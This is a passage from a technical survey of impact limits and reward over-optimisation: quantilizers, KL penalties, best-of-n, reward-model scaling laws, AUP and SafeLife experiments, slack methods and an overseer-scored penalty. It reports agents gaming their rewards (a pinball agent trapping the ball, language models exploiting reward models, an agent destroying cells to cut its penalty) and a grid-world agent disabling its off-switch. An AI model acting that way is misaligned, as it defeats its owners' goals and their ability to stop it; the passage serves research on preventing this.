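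The guarantee covers harms that the score leaves out, but a score can leave out benefits too. Carey shows that if the unscored part of an action's value has a floor and no ceiling, either copying the reference or maximising the score gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer between the two. MIRI adds that much depends on the choice of reference, and that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, a plant might have three valves that cause an explosion if all are fully open. If the reference opens each one fully one time in a hundred, independently of the others, it opens all three one time in a million. An agent that chooses each setting separately with q = 0.1 may open each valve one time in ten and all three one time in a thousand, so the risk grows a thousandfold even though each decision stays within its factor of ten. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers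 to problems with many steps, but it assumes that costs are independent, which does not seem to hold for the three valves.

Carey also tried quantilizers in three simulated tasks, training them to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In a pinball game, an agent that maximised the score trapped the ball between two bumpers and nudged the table to keep it there, which the experiment counted as cheating. Quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better at making a one-legged robot hop forwards, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at pinball and at driving a car up a hill. Pinball was the only task to which the guarantee applied. A practical difficulty is that a small q discards most of the data. The top tenth of the 380 recorded pinball games,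 for example, is only 38 games.

### Distance limits in language-model training

Developers of language models often limit how far a model departs from a reference. They train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The true benefit is how good the answers are, which the score only estimates. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) warns that a large model can quickly find shortcuts in the reward model, and describes a penalty on distance from the starting model as the most common remedy.

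The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained model gives answer a with probability P(a), and the starting model gives it with probability D(a), then

KL = Σ P(a) × log(P(a) / D(a))

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Training maximises the average reward minus β × KL, so each nat of divergence lowers the objective by β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. This makes the penalty work more like a cap.

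A quantilizer's KL divergence from its reference is log(1/q) nats, or 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9 nats for the three values of q in the table. But KL divergence is an average over actions, whereas a quantilizer limits how much likelier each action can become. If training raises the probability of a disastrous answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, this adds only 0.006 nats. A quantilizer with a KL divergence of 0.006 nats could make any answer at most 1.006 times as likely as it is under the reference. A small KL divergence therefore protects against rare disasters much less than a quantilizer's limit does.

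Developers can also improve answers without further training by using best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The distance from ordinary behaviour is log n − (n − 1)/n nats. An answer can be picked only if it is among the n written, so it becomes at most n times as likely as before, and the quantilizer's harm bound applies with q = 1/n. The average score is slightly lower than a quantilizer's. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.76 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

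### The measured curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of a language model's answers changes as the model moves away from its starting point. Because human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a GPT-3-type language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and scored the answers with the gold model. In most of the reinforcement learning runs, they set the KL penalty to zero and recorded the distance from the starting point as training went on.

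The proxy's reward kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL distance, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

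The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Let x be d divided by its value at the peak. As a fraction of its peak value, the gold score is then x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning, whatever α and β are.

| KL distance, as a multiple of the best distance | Share of the largest gain, best-of-n | Share of the largest gain, reinforcement learning |
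|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 44% | 60% |
| 1/4 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at a quarter of the best distance loses 15% to 25% of the gain, while going to four times the best distance loses 39% to 100%. Developers who know the best distance only to within a factor of four should therefore err on the low side. The top right figure is the least reliable, because the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

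The peak depended on the quality of the reward model. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked at a greater distance and a higher value. The size of the language model had surprisingly little effect, and models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a distance limit chosen for one method can be badly wrong for the other.

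At any given distance, the gold score was the same with a KL penalty as without it, so the penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the curve. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

One example from Gao and colleagues shows the fall on a single question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and among 100 it scored an answer about a tornado highest. From the first of these to the second, the proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy's highest score went to one about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold model is evidently an imperfect judge too, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves don't capture any gap between its scores and what people want.

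*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Correcting for answer length, which models commonly exploit, did not remove the fall in quality.

### Why the tail of the errors matters

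An answer can get a very high reward because it is very good or because the reward model's error is large. Which is more likely depends on how rare large errors are. Suppose half the answers are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. Suppose also that the reward is the true value plus a random error. An answer with a reward of 10 is then either good with an error of 9 or bad with an error of 10.

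If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9, which would mean the answer is good, is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, which would mean it is bad. The answer is therefore almost certainly good. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls by a constant factor for each extra unit, the chance that it is good is 73%, and a higher reward would not raise that chance. If the probability of an error is inversely proportional to the cube of its size, the chance is 58% at a reward of 10 and 51% at a reward of 100, so selecting for extreme rewards does little better than picking at random.

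Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the general version for best-of-n, assuming that true quality has a maximum and that the reward model's errors are independent of true quality. As n grows, quality approaches the maximum with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and returns to the starting average with heavy-tailed errors. Quality never ends up below the starting average under these assumptions, but it can if the reward model is least reliable about bad answers, because most of the extreme rewards then go to bad answers, even with normal errors.

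Heavy tails do more damage when the limit is on KL. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policy gets an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance. For example, suppose the chance of an error in the reward above x is 1/x². A model that produces errors above 1,000 in one answer out of a hundred, instead of one in a million, raises its average reward by about 20 at a distance of 0.08 nats. It can get the same increase by producing errors above a million in one answer out of 100,000, at a distance of only 0.00015 nats. Nearly all its answers are then unchanged by training, so the true benefit hardly changes.

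Best-of-n avoids the worst of this problem because it makes no answer more than n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the gain in reward from best-of-n can grow only as a power of log n. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward also prevents the problem, much as a bounded score helped with a penalty on impact.

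The result reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty then raises the true benefit without limit, if quality has no maximum. The two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, although one gave ambiguous results on random text. They also searched for text that one of the models would score too highly. Including the best example they found in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and future reward models could have heavier tails.

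### Recent results

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the best distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, the gain from a distance of K nats and M comparisons is at most about

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A distance much below log(pM) wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. If pM rises from a thousand to a million, the useful distance doubles from 6.9 to 13.8 nats, but the largest gain rises by only 41%. The law fitted experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation.

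Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, dispute the square-root rule. They derive an exact formula for the largest gain under a KL penalty, which equals the penalty weight times the sum of the KL distances in both directions. For normal rewards this gain is σ√(2K), so the two papers agree in that case but can differ in others. In tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-n came close to the largest possible gain, while two common reinforcement learning methods fell well short. Some of the loss in benefit under a distance limit therefore comes from the training method.

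Sources agree less about how often quality falls in practice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" when the reward is a learned model. Gui and colleagues examined public data with 32 answers per prompt and 65 combinations of task and reward model, and found a fall rarely and only in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, no reward model that was given both question and answer produced a clear fall when used to pick the best of up to 256 answers. When one reward model was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at the best of 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at the best of 256.

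These tests stayed closer to the starting model than Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment, which reached 10 nats. Best-of-32 sampling is 2.5 nats from the starting model, and best-of-256 is 4.5. Reward models may have improved enough to move the peak farther out, but these tests can't show that it has disappeared.

A small distance does not guarantee safety either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a language model as it trained on legal questions. Between the 15th and 45th training steps, its reward rose while its accuracy fell from 50% to 33%, and the reported KL distance grew only from 0.0009 to 0.007 nats. By the end of training, the model wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon, and was wrong far more often than before. The early figures come from only 84 test questions. If the reported distance is an average per token (a word or part of a word), as is common in this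 kind of training, the distance over a whole answer would be much larger.

Developers also can't rule out a later fall in performance by testing at a modest distance. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) considers a reward model that ranks the very best answers in reverse order. With such a model, performance can look acceptable at small KL distances and then collapse as the distance grows. Gui and colleagues calculate that if a reward model is wrong only about the top 1 in 10,000 answers, best-of-32 picks one of those answers 0.3% of the time, too rarely for most tests to detect, while best-of-10,000 picks one 63% of the time. They advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the number of answers they have tested.

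## Experiments in simulated worlds

The curves from language-model training describe departure from ordinary behaviour. Researchers have studied how benefit changes with a limit on impact itself in small simulated worlds, where they can set the limit anywhere and let the agent break things. The agents in the main experiments, which date from 2019 to 2022, were small programs that learned a single kind of world from scratch, so the results don't show what current systems can do. But researchers did measure how well the agents did the task, and what happened to their surroundings, at several settings of a limit.

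### Five grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP, which penalizes changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals, in five worlds with a few dozen possible states each. Completing the task earns 1 point, and each world has one side effect with a hidden penalty of 2 points.

| World | Task | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Reach the goal | Pushing a crate into a corner, where it stays for good |
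| Damage | Reach the goal | Bumping into a person who paces back and forth |
| Correction | Reach the goal | Disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the run after two steps |
| Offset | Rescue a vase from a conveyor belt | Putting the vase back on the belt |
| Interference | Reach the goal | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person |

An agent with no penalty caused the side effect in Options, Damage and Correction. AUP achieved the best outcome in all five worlds. In Correction, the best outcome is to leave the task unfinished, because the agent can reach the goal only by disabling its off-switch. If the unpenalized agent finished its task in every world, its total score was 5 and its total true benefit was −1. AUP's total score and true benefit were both 4. The limit therefore reduced the total score by a fifth, and the whole loss came from Correction.

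Small changes to the measure undid this result. When AUP penalized only losses of ability, the agent disabled the off-switch. When AUP measured change from the starting state, the agent stopped the pallet. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent put the vase back. Relative reachability, which penalizes only losses and also uses the never-acted baseline, failed the Correction and Offset tests. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also penalized gains.

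When the penalty weight λ is above 1, the agent never reaches the goal, because of the way a run ends. Once the agent arrives, it can't pursue any of its auxiliary goals, so every Qᵢ(s, a) is 0. The penalty for the last step is then

PENALTY = Σᵢ | 0 − Qᵢ(s, no-op) | = SCALE

and the agent receives

1 − λ × PENALTY / SCALE = 1 − λ

At the default λ of 0.67, this is 0.33. At any λ above 1 it is negative, and the agent does better by staying away from the goal. Finishing has an impact of 1 and a score of 1, so the agent won't finish if the allowance R is below 1. This threshold is the same whichever auxiliary goals the designers choose, because the penalty and the scale change together, but it depends on the run ending. A cleaning robot can still turn to other goals after finishing a room, so the same formula could give finishing a much smaller impact.

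Small values of λ brought the side effect back in Options. Later rewards are worth 0.4% less to the agent for each step of delay, so the penalty must outweigh the small advantage of a shortcut past the crate. Suppose the safe route takes two more steps and wedging the crate has a scaled penalty of 0.1. Apart from the penalties for ordinary steps, the delay lowers the agent's score by about 0.008 × (1 − λ), and wedging the crate lowers it by 0.1 × λ. The agent takes the shortcut once λ falls below about 0.07.

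In this invented example, the useful values of λ run from 0.07 to 1, a factor of 14, so designers who started above 1 and kept halving λ would easily find one.

Such a search can fail in Correction. The simplest version of AUP, which doesn't plan ahead, compares the agent's abilities one step after acting with its abilities one step after waiting. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With the experiment's discounting, this goal has a value of 250 if the agent disables the switch immediately. If the agent waits one step, the value is 249, because it could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250. AUP with planning avoids this mistake by looking several steps ahead, to a point where a passive agent would already be off.

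Without planning, the agent left the off switch alone only when the penalty weight λ was above 1, and at those weights it did not reach the goal in Options. No single weight let this version both reach that goal and allow shutdown in the other world.

In these experiments, the agent either reaches the goal or doesn't, and the crate is either stuck or free. As λ falls in Options, the score jumps from 0 to 1, and at some lower λ the true benefit drops from 1 to −1. An experiment like this can locate these sudden changes, but it can't show whether returns diminish between them, because the agent has no plan that does half the job with half the impact. Averaging over many trials would give a smoother curve, but it would mostly show how often training succeeded.

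Two later studies in grid worlds changed what the measure protects. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues reward an agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. This reward alone can lead the agent to stop other agents from doing anything irreversible, so the researchers exclude tasks that would have become impossible by default. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argue that the measure should explicitly count effects on others, because protecting the agent's own abilities is not enough. For example, a crate left in a doorway that only people use might take no options away from a robot.

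### SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a richer set of worlds for *SafeLife 1.0*, based on the grid of cells in Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three live neighbours, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. One careless step by the agent can therefore set off changes that spread across the grid.

The agent walks through the grid, adding or removing cells next to it. In some levels, it earns three points for each living cell it creates on a blue square, and in others, one point for each red cell it removes. Nearby green patterns do not affect the reward. Some levels also have spawners, which produce yellow cells at random.

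Wainwright and Eckersley measure side effects by comparing the green patterns at the end with those in a copy of the level where the agent never acted. Moving a cell a short distance counts less than destroying it. The penalty during training is cruder. The agent loses λ points for every cell, of any colour, that differs from the level's starting state, and regains them if it restores the cell. They did not use the test measure in training because they wanted to see whether an agent can avoid side effects that nobody has listed.

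The next table gives the results on 100 levels of each type, with ten attempts at each level. Performance and damage are fractions of the maximum possible. The last column shows the performance lost divided by the damage avoided, both relative to the row above.

| Task | λ | Performance | Damage to green patterns | Performance lost per unit of damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
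| | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0 |
| | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 2.0 |
| | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | damage unchanged |
| Removing, no spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 1.0 |
| | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0 |
| | 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 3.0 |
| | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | performance rose |
| Creating, with spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | – |
| | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 1.8 |
| | 1 | 0.29 | 0.23 | damage rose |
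| | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| Removing, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | – |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.1 |

Without spawners, raising λ has diminishing returns. In the creation task, raising it from 0 to 1 avoids 40% of the damage and reduces performance by an eighth. In the removal task, it avoids 30% of the damage and reduces performance by 8%. Raising λ further, from 1 to 1.5, loses four or five times as much performance per unit of damage avoided.

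The same results show how much performance an agent gains as its limit is loosened. An agent that stands still scores zero for both performance and damage. In the removal task, the first 0.10 of damage comes with 0.53 of performance, or 5.3 per unit of damage. The next 0.09 adds 1.9 per unit, and the last 0.08 adds only 0.75 per unit. In the creation task, the gain stays at about 2 per unit until damage reaches 0.21, then falls to about 0.4. Tightening the limit enough to cut damage from 0.21 to 0.13, a reduction of 38%, therefore also reduces performance by 36%.

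The best setting depends on how much the damage matters. Suppose each unit of damage cancels h units of performance. λ = 1 is the best setting tested for both tasks if h is between 0.75 and about 1.9. Wainwright and Eckersley also consider λ = 1 a good compromise, although they call the resulting safety "still quite poor". If h is above about 1.9, λ = 2 is best. But once h exceeds about 2.1, the creation agent does more harm than good at every setting, while the removal agent is worth running until h reaches 5.3.

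Each row in the table describes a single trained agent, so differences of a few hundredths may be luck. In the removal task, the agent trained with λ = 2 did better than the one trained with λ = 1.5 on both performance and damage, a difference that a tighter limit shouldn't cause.

The performance score also doesn't measure time. In the removal task without spawners, the agent took an average of 69 steps per level with no penalty and 153 with λ = 1, so an owner who cares about speed has lost more than the 8% in the table.

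### When the penalty is on the wrong thing

In the removal task with spawners, the green column alone is misleading. At λ = 0.5, damage to the green patterns falls from 0.28 to 0.23, but disturbance of the yellow ones rises from 0.09 to 0.91. (The yellow measure is about 0.1 even if the agent leaves those patterns alone, because they are random.) The penalty applies to any departure from the starting state, so the agent can reduce it by destroying new yellow cells as they appear. If both colours matter equally, the limit tripled the damage. It also reduced performance by 8% and made the agent take more than seven times as long.

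In a third type of level, the agent's only task was to find the exit. The direct route to it led through fragile green patterns, while the yellow patterns would grow back if disturbed. The agent reached the exit in 64% of attempts with no penalty, 6.7% with λ = 0.1, and 3.4% with λ = 0.2. Damage to the green patterns rose from 0.62 to 0.65 and then 0.75 as the penalty increased. The agent had no memory and easily got stuck in loops, which may explain part of the drop in success.

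A penalty weight (λ) of 0.5 had almost no effect on the creation task without spawners, but a weight of 0.1 ruined navigation. Designers who tuned λ in one kind of level would not have learned how it affected the other, even though the physics and the penalty were the same.

### AUP in SafeLife

A measure based on abilities might avoid these faults, but it is harder to compute in a world this large. Computing relative reachability means checking every pair of states. A grid world with 50 states has 2,500 pairs, while SafeLife has billions of states, which makes more than a billion billion pairs. AUP needs only the value of each auxiliary goal, but in SafeLife even those values were too hard to learn for the random goals used in the grid worlds.

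Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) avoided this problem in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number. They used that number as the only auxiliary goal, without choosing it for its meaning. The agent spent the next million steps learning to pursue this goal and the remaining 3.9 million learning the real task under the AUP penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

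The next table compares AUP with an agent that had no penalty but used the same learning method, proximal policy optimization (PPO).

| Task | AUP's reward, compared with no penalty | AUP's side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creating, few green cells | slightly higher | 28% |
| Removing | about equal | about 75% |
| Creating, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Creating, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

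In three of the four tasks, the agent lost no reward, and in two it gained some. The gains must come from training, because an agent that had already found its highest-scoring plan could not score higher with a penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest that the AUP penalty may work as a shaping reward, an extra signal that steers learning towards the task. A better-trained agent may still face a trade-off between score and impact, so these results don't necessarily contradict *SafeLife 1.0*, in which the impact penalty almost always reduced performance.

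Turner and colleagues also tested the cruder penalty, which applies to every changed cell. In the three tasks without spawners, it limited side effects about as well as AUP or better, but the agent earned less reward. With spawners, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. AUP did better partly because it penalizes reversible changes only slightly. An agent can push a crate aside and put it back later, so moving the crate hardly affects what the agent can do.

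Turner and colleagues say that AUP "incurs modest overhead". Each training run took 8 hours on a graphics processor, a third longer than the unpenalized agent's 6 hours. The AUP agent also spent 1.1 million of its 5 million steps on preparation, though in two of the tasks it still matched the unpenalized agent's final reward within the 5 million steps. This overhead occurs only once, during training. In the creation task with more green cells, the penalty also had a continuing effect. The agent earned less reward and took about 780 steps per level, compared with 472 for the unpenalized agent.

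To test how the limit affects the result, Turner and colleagues varied the final λ over 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 in the easiest creation task. At 0.1, the agent kept 98% of the unpenalized agent's reward and caused just over half its side effects, compared with 28% in the main comparison. At 0.5 it became more cautious, and at 1 and 5 it stopped moving entirely. Here too, performance falls from nearly full to none as λ rises by a factor of about ten or less, but four settings are too few to trace a curve.

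The gradual increase in λ was important because an agent that is penalized severely before it has learned the task settles on doing nothing and has no reason to try anything else. In the cautious procedure, designers do the reverse, starting with a tight limit and loosening it. Starting with a loose limit is harmless in a simulation, but an agent trained this way in a real factory would do its damage early. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AUP doesn't prevent serious mistakes during training.

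The main comparison also tested agents on the same eight levels they had trained on. As the number of training levels grew, side effects tended to increase, although AUP always caused fewer than the unpenalized agent. AUP needed about five auxiliary goals to perform well in one of the grid worlds, but in SafeLife it performed well with one and poorly with more than two, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why.

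### Limiting the loss instead of the impact

Designers can also start from the other quantity. Instead of choosing how much impact to allow and finding out what it costs, they can choose how much task value they are prepared to lose and have the agent minimise side effects within that budget. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, call this budget the slack. If V* is the best expected task value, V(π) is the value of policy π, and N(π) is the expected penalty for its side effects, the agent chooses π to

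minimise N(π), subject to V* − V(π) ≤ δ

where δ is the slack. The task and the side effects can have different units, such as minutes of delay and the price of cleaning a rug, because the agent never adds them together.

A designer can calculate the smallest slack needed to avoid every side effect by solving the task twice, once with all actions available and once without the actions that cause side effects. The slack is the difference in task value between the two solutions. If the task has no solution without those actions, the side effects are unavoidable and the designer has to choose a slack by judgement.

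In one test world, a car splashes water when it drives through puddles at high speed. Crossing a square costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. The penalty for a splash is 10 if a pedestrian is near and 5 otherwise. Suppose a 20-square route has three puddles, one next to a pedestrian. Driving fast throughout costs 20, and slowing down for every puddle costs 23, so avoiding all splashes needs a slack of 3, or 15% of the task cost.

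| Slack | Best use of it | Penalty for splashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drive fast throughout | 20 |
| 1 | Slow down beside the pedestrian | 10 |
| 2 | Slow down at one more puddle | 5 |
| 3 | Slow down at all three puddles | 0 |

The first unit of slack removes twice as much harm as either of the others, because the agent uses it on the worst side effect. Returns also diminish here, so the first small sacrifice of task value can remove a large share of the harm.

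*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) tested the method on this driving task and on a robot that pushes a box across a room with a rug it can dirty. Each task had five maps of 15 by 15 squares, and the slack ranged from 40% to 100% of the calculated amount. As slack increased, the average penalty for side effects tended to fall, while performance on the task hardly changed.

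That small change is to be expected, since the calculated slack was typically within 15% of the task's cost, and a test at 40% of the slack therefore gave up at most about 6%. In these worlds, an owner could usually avoid every side effect by accepting a delay of 15% or less. That figure depends on the maps, however. If the only dry road were ten times longer, the owner might reasonably prefer some splashing.

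Slack shares a weakness with a cap, in that neither specifies how much task value a given reduction in impact is worth. An agent will use all of its slack even for a tiny reduction. In an example from Saisubramanian and colleagues, a slack of 25% of the task value leaves a penalty of 3, and a slack of 50% removes it. An agent with the larger slack will give up the additional 25% of the task value to remove that penalty, whether or not its owners think the trade is worthwhile.

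Slack is also unsuitable for preventing catastrophes. It is measured from the highest score, which in the paperclip factory is the catastrophe's 1.0. With a slack of 0.4, the agent must score at least 0.6, and the plan with the least impact that does so is B, the rebuilt production line. With a slack of 0.3, it chooses C, the second factory. With a slack of 0.25, only the catastrophe scores high enough, so designers can be willing to lose a quarter of the score for safety and still get the catastrophe. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) accept in their survey of the field, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, that the method does not suit safety-critical effects, because it puts the task first.

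Unlike AUP, the slack method needs somebody to tell the agent which effects are bad. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. When the agent asked about randomly chosen actions, 500 answers were enough to reduce side effects substantially. Correcting the agent as it worked took fewer answers but required constant supervision. If people objected only to severe effects, the agent never learned about mild ones. Feedback helped much less when the agent couldn't perceive what mattered, such as whether it was on the rug.

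The same experiments included a penalty adapted from relative reachability, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9. The penalty performed poorly when it used a model of side effects learned from random questions, no matter how many answers the agent received. With a perfect model, it sometimes did about as well as an agent that knew every side effect in advance. Even after the experimenters had picked the best weight, performance depended heavily on what the agent knew about side effects.

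When side effects are unavoidable, Saisubramanian and colleagues propose changing the surroundings instead of the limit. If rugs cover the whole floor, a robot pushing a box across it will dirty one however much slack it has, but a person can roll up a rug first to make a harmless plan possible. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends slack to several agents whose side effects depend on one another. In two test worlds, agents that coordinated to reduce side effects did better than agents that did not.

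### From a simulated allowance to a real one

Nobody can copy a number from these experiments into a real system. The default λ was 0.67 in the grid worlds and 0.1 for AUP in SafeLife, while the best compromise for the cruder SafeLife penalty was 1. These values don't show which limit was tighter, because each multiplies a different quantity. For example, the grid-world formula divides the penalty by the agent's total ability, but the SafeLife version of AUP does not. The share of performance an agent keeps as damage falls is easier to compare across worlds, but it varied widely between tasks even within SafeLife.

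Experiments in simulated worlds also can't show how much more impact a catastrophe has than useful work. The worst event in the grid worlds carries a 2-point penalty, and the worst in SafeLife is a board with no green patterns left. Experimenters could add a larger disaster, but they would have to decide how much impact it had, which is the number a designer needs to know, so they would only be measuring a buffer they had built in.

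Wainwright and Eckersley note that their agents in SafeLife often disrupted the board by mistake, and also ignored the green patterns when the reward gave no reason to avoid them. Side effects fell by 30% to 50% early in training, as the agents learned to concentrate on the task, but further improvement did not make them safer. A more skilful agent would cause less accidental damage but might find more ways to gain from damage, so the balance between benefit and harm at a given λ could shift either way.

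The experimenters also choose which hazards a simulated world contains, so it leaves out any they didn't think of. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that emerged only once people were using the product. They started a public collection of such cases because research on side effects had relied on toy worlds.

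Failure in a toy world is more informative than success. If a penalty makes an agent destroy yellow cells to keep a board looking as it did at the start, a designer has good reason not to use that penalty in a garden, where plants also grow without the agent's help. AUP's success on eight familiar levels is a much weaker reason to trust it there. Before settling on a limit, designers would need to test the agent on the tasks it is meant to do, starting with a limit tight enough that a mistake in the impact measure does little harm.

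## Experiments with language-model agents

Language-model agents write commands, send messages and edit files. In grid worlds, AUP calculates an action's impact from its value for a set of other goals, but designers can't easily do the same for these actions.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati replace those values with scores from a panel of overseers. An overseer can be a weaker language model or any other program that gives an action a number. At each step, the agent has several candidate actions and gives each a score U. One candidate is a cautious default, such as doing nothing or asking the owner. The overseers score all the candidates too, and an action's penalty is the total difference between their scores for it and their scores for the default:

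penalty(a) = Σᵢ | qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(default) |

The agent then picks the action with the highest U(a) − λ × penalty(a), and takes the default if there is a tie.

This penalty reflects impact only to the extent that the overseers notice it, and it applies to any departure from the default, including improvements. For example, if the default is an evasive answer, an overseer that scores honesty may give it 4 and a frank answer 9, which adds 5 to the frank answer's penalty.

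### Three updates of the penalty weight

Designers using this method don't choose λ. They choose a target rate of harm, α, and a program changes λ after every step:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss ranges from 0 (no harm) to 1, and η is the step size. (This α is unrelated to the buffer.) A harmful step raises λ, and a harmless one lowers it slightly.

Suppose an office agent can email a client immediately, which it scores at 8, or ask its owner first, which is the default and scores 3. The overseers' scores for the two actions differ by 10 in total. Emailing immediately gains 5 over asking, so the agent does it only if λ is below 5/10 = 0.5. Let the target rate be 10%, the step size 0.1 and the starting λ 0.45, and assume emailing without asking always does harm.

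| Step | λ before | Result for sending (asking gives 3) | Choice | Loss | Change in λ | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 | Send | 1 | 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = +0.09 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 8 − 5.4 = 2.6 | Ask | 0 | 0.1 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.01 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 8 − 5.3 = 2.7 | Ask | 0 | −0.01 | 0.52 |

If the same choice keeps coming up, the agent asks three more times, until λ reaches 0.49, and then sends another email without asking. That raises λ to 0.58, and nine harmless steps bring it back to 0.49. From then on, the agent does harm in exactly one step out of ten, which is the target rate.

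### What the guarantee covers

Adding up the updates over T steps shows why the long-run rate is under control:

final λ − starting λ = η × (total loss − α × T)

Above some threshold, λ̄, the penalty outweighs every possible gain and the agent always takes the default, which the method assumes to be harmless. If λ starts no more than one step size above λ̄, it never rises further than that. The left side therefore has a limit, and

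average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − starting λ)/η + 1) / T

If λ̄ is 1, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.1, the last term is 11/T. With a target of 5%, the average loss is at most 16% after 100 steps and 6.1% after 1,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces, but it requires someone to observe the harm. If reports of harm arrive up to 20 steps late, the bound rises by 20/T, or 20 percentage points after 100 steps.

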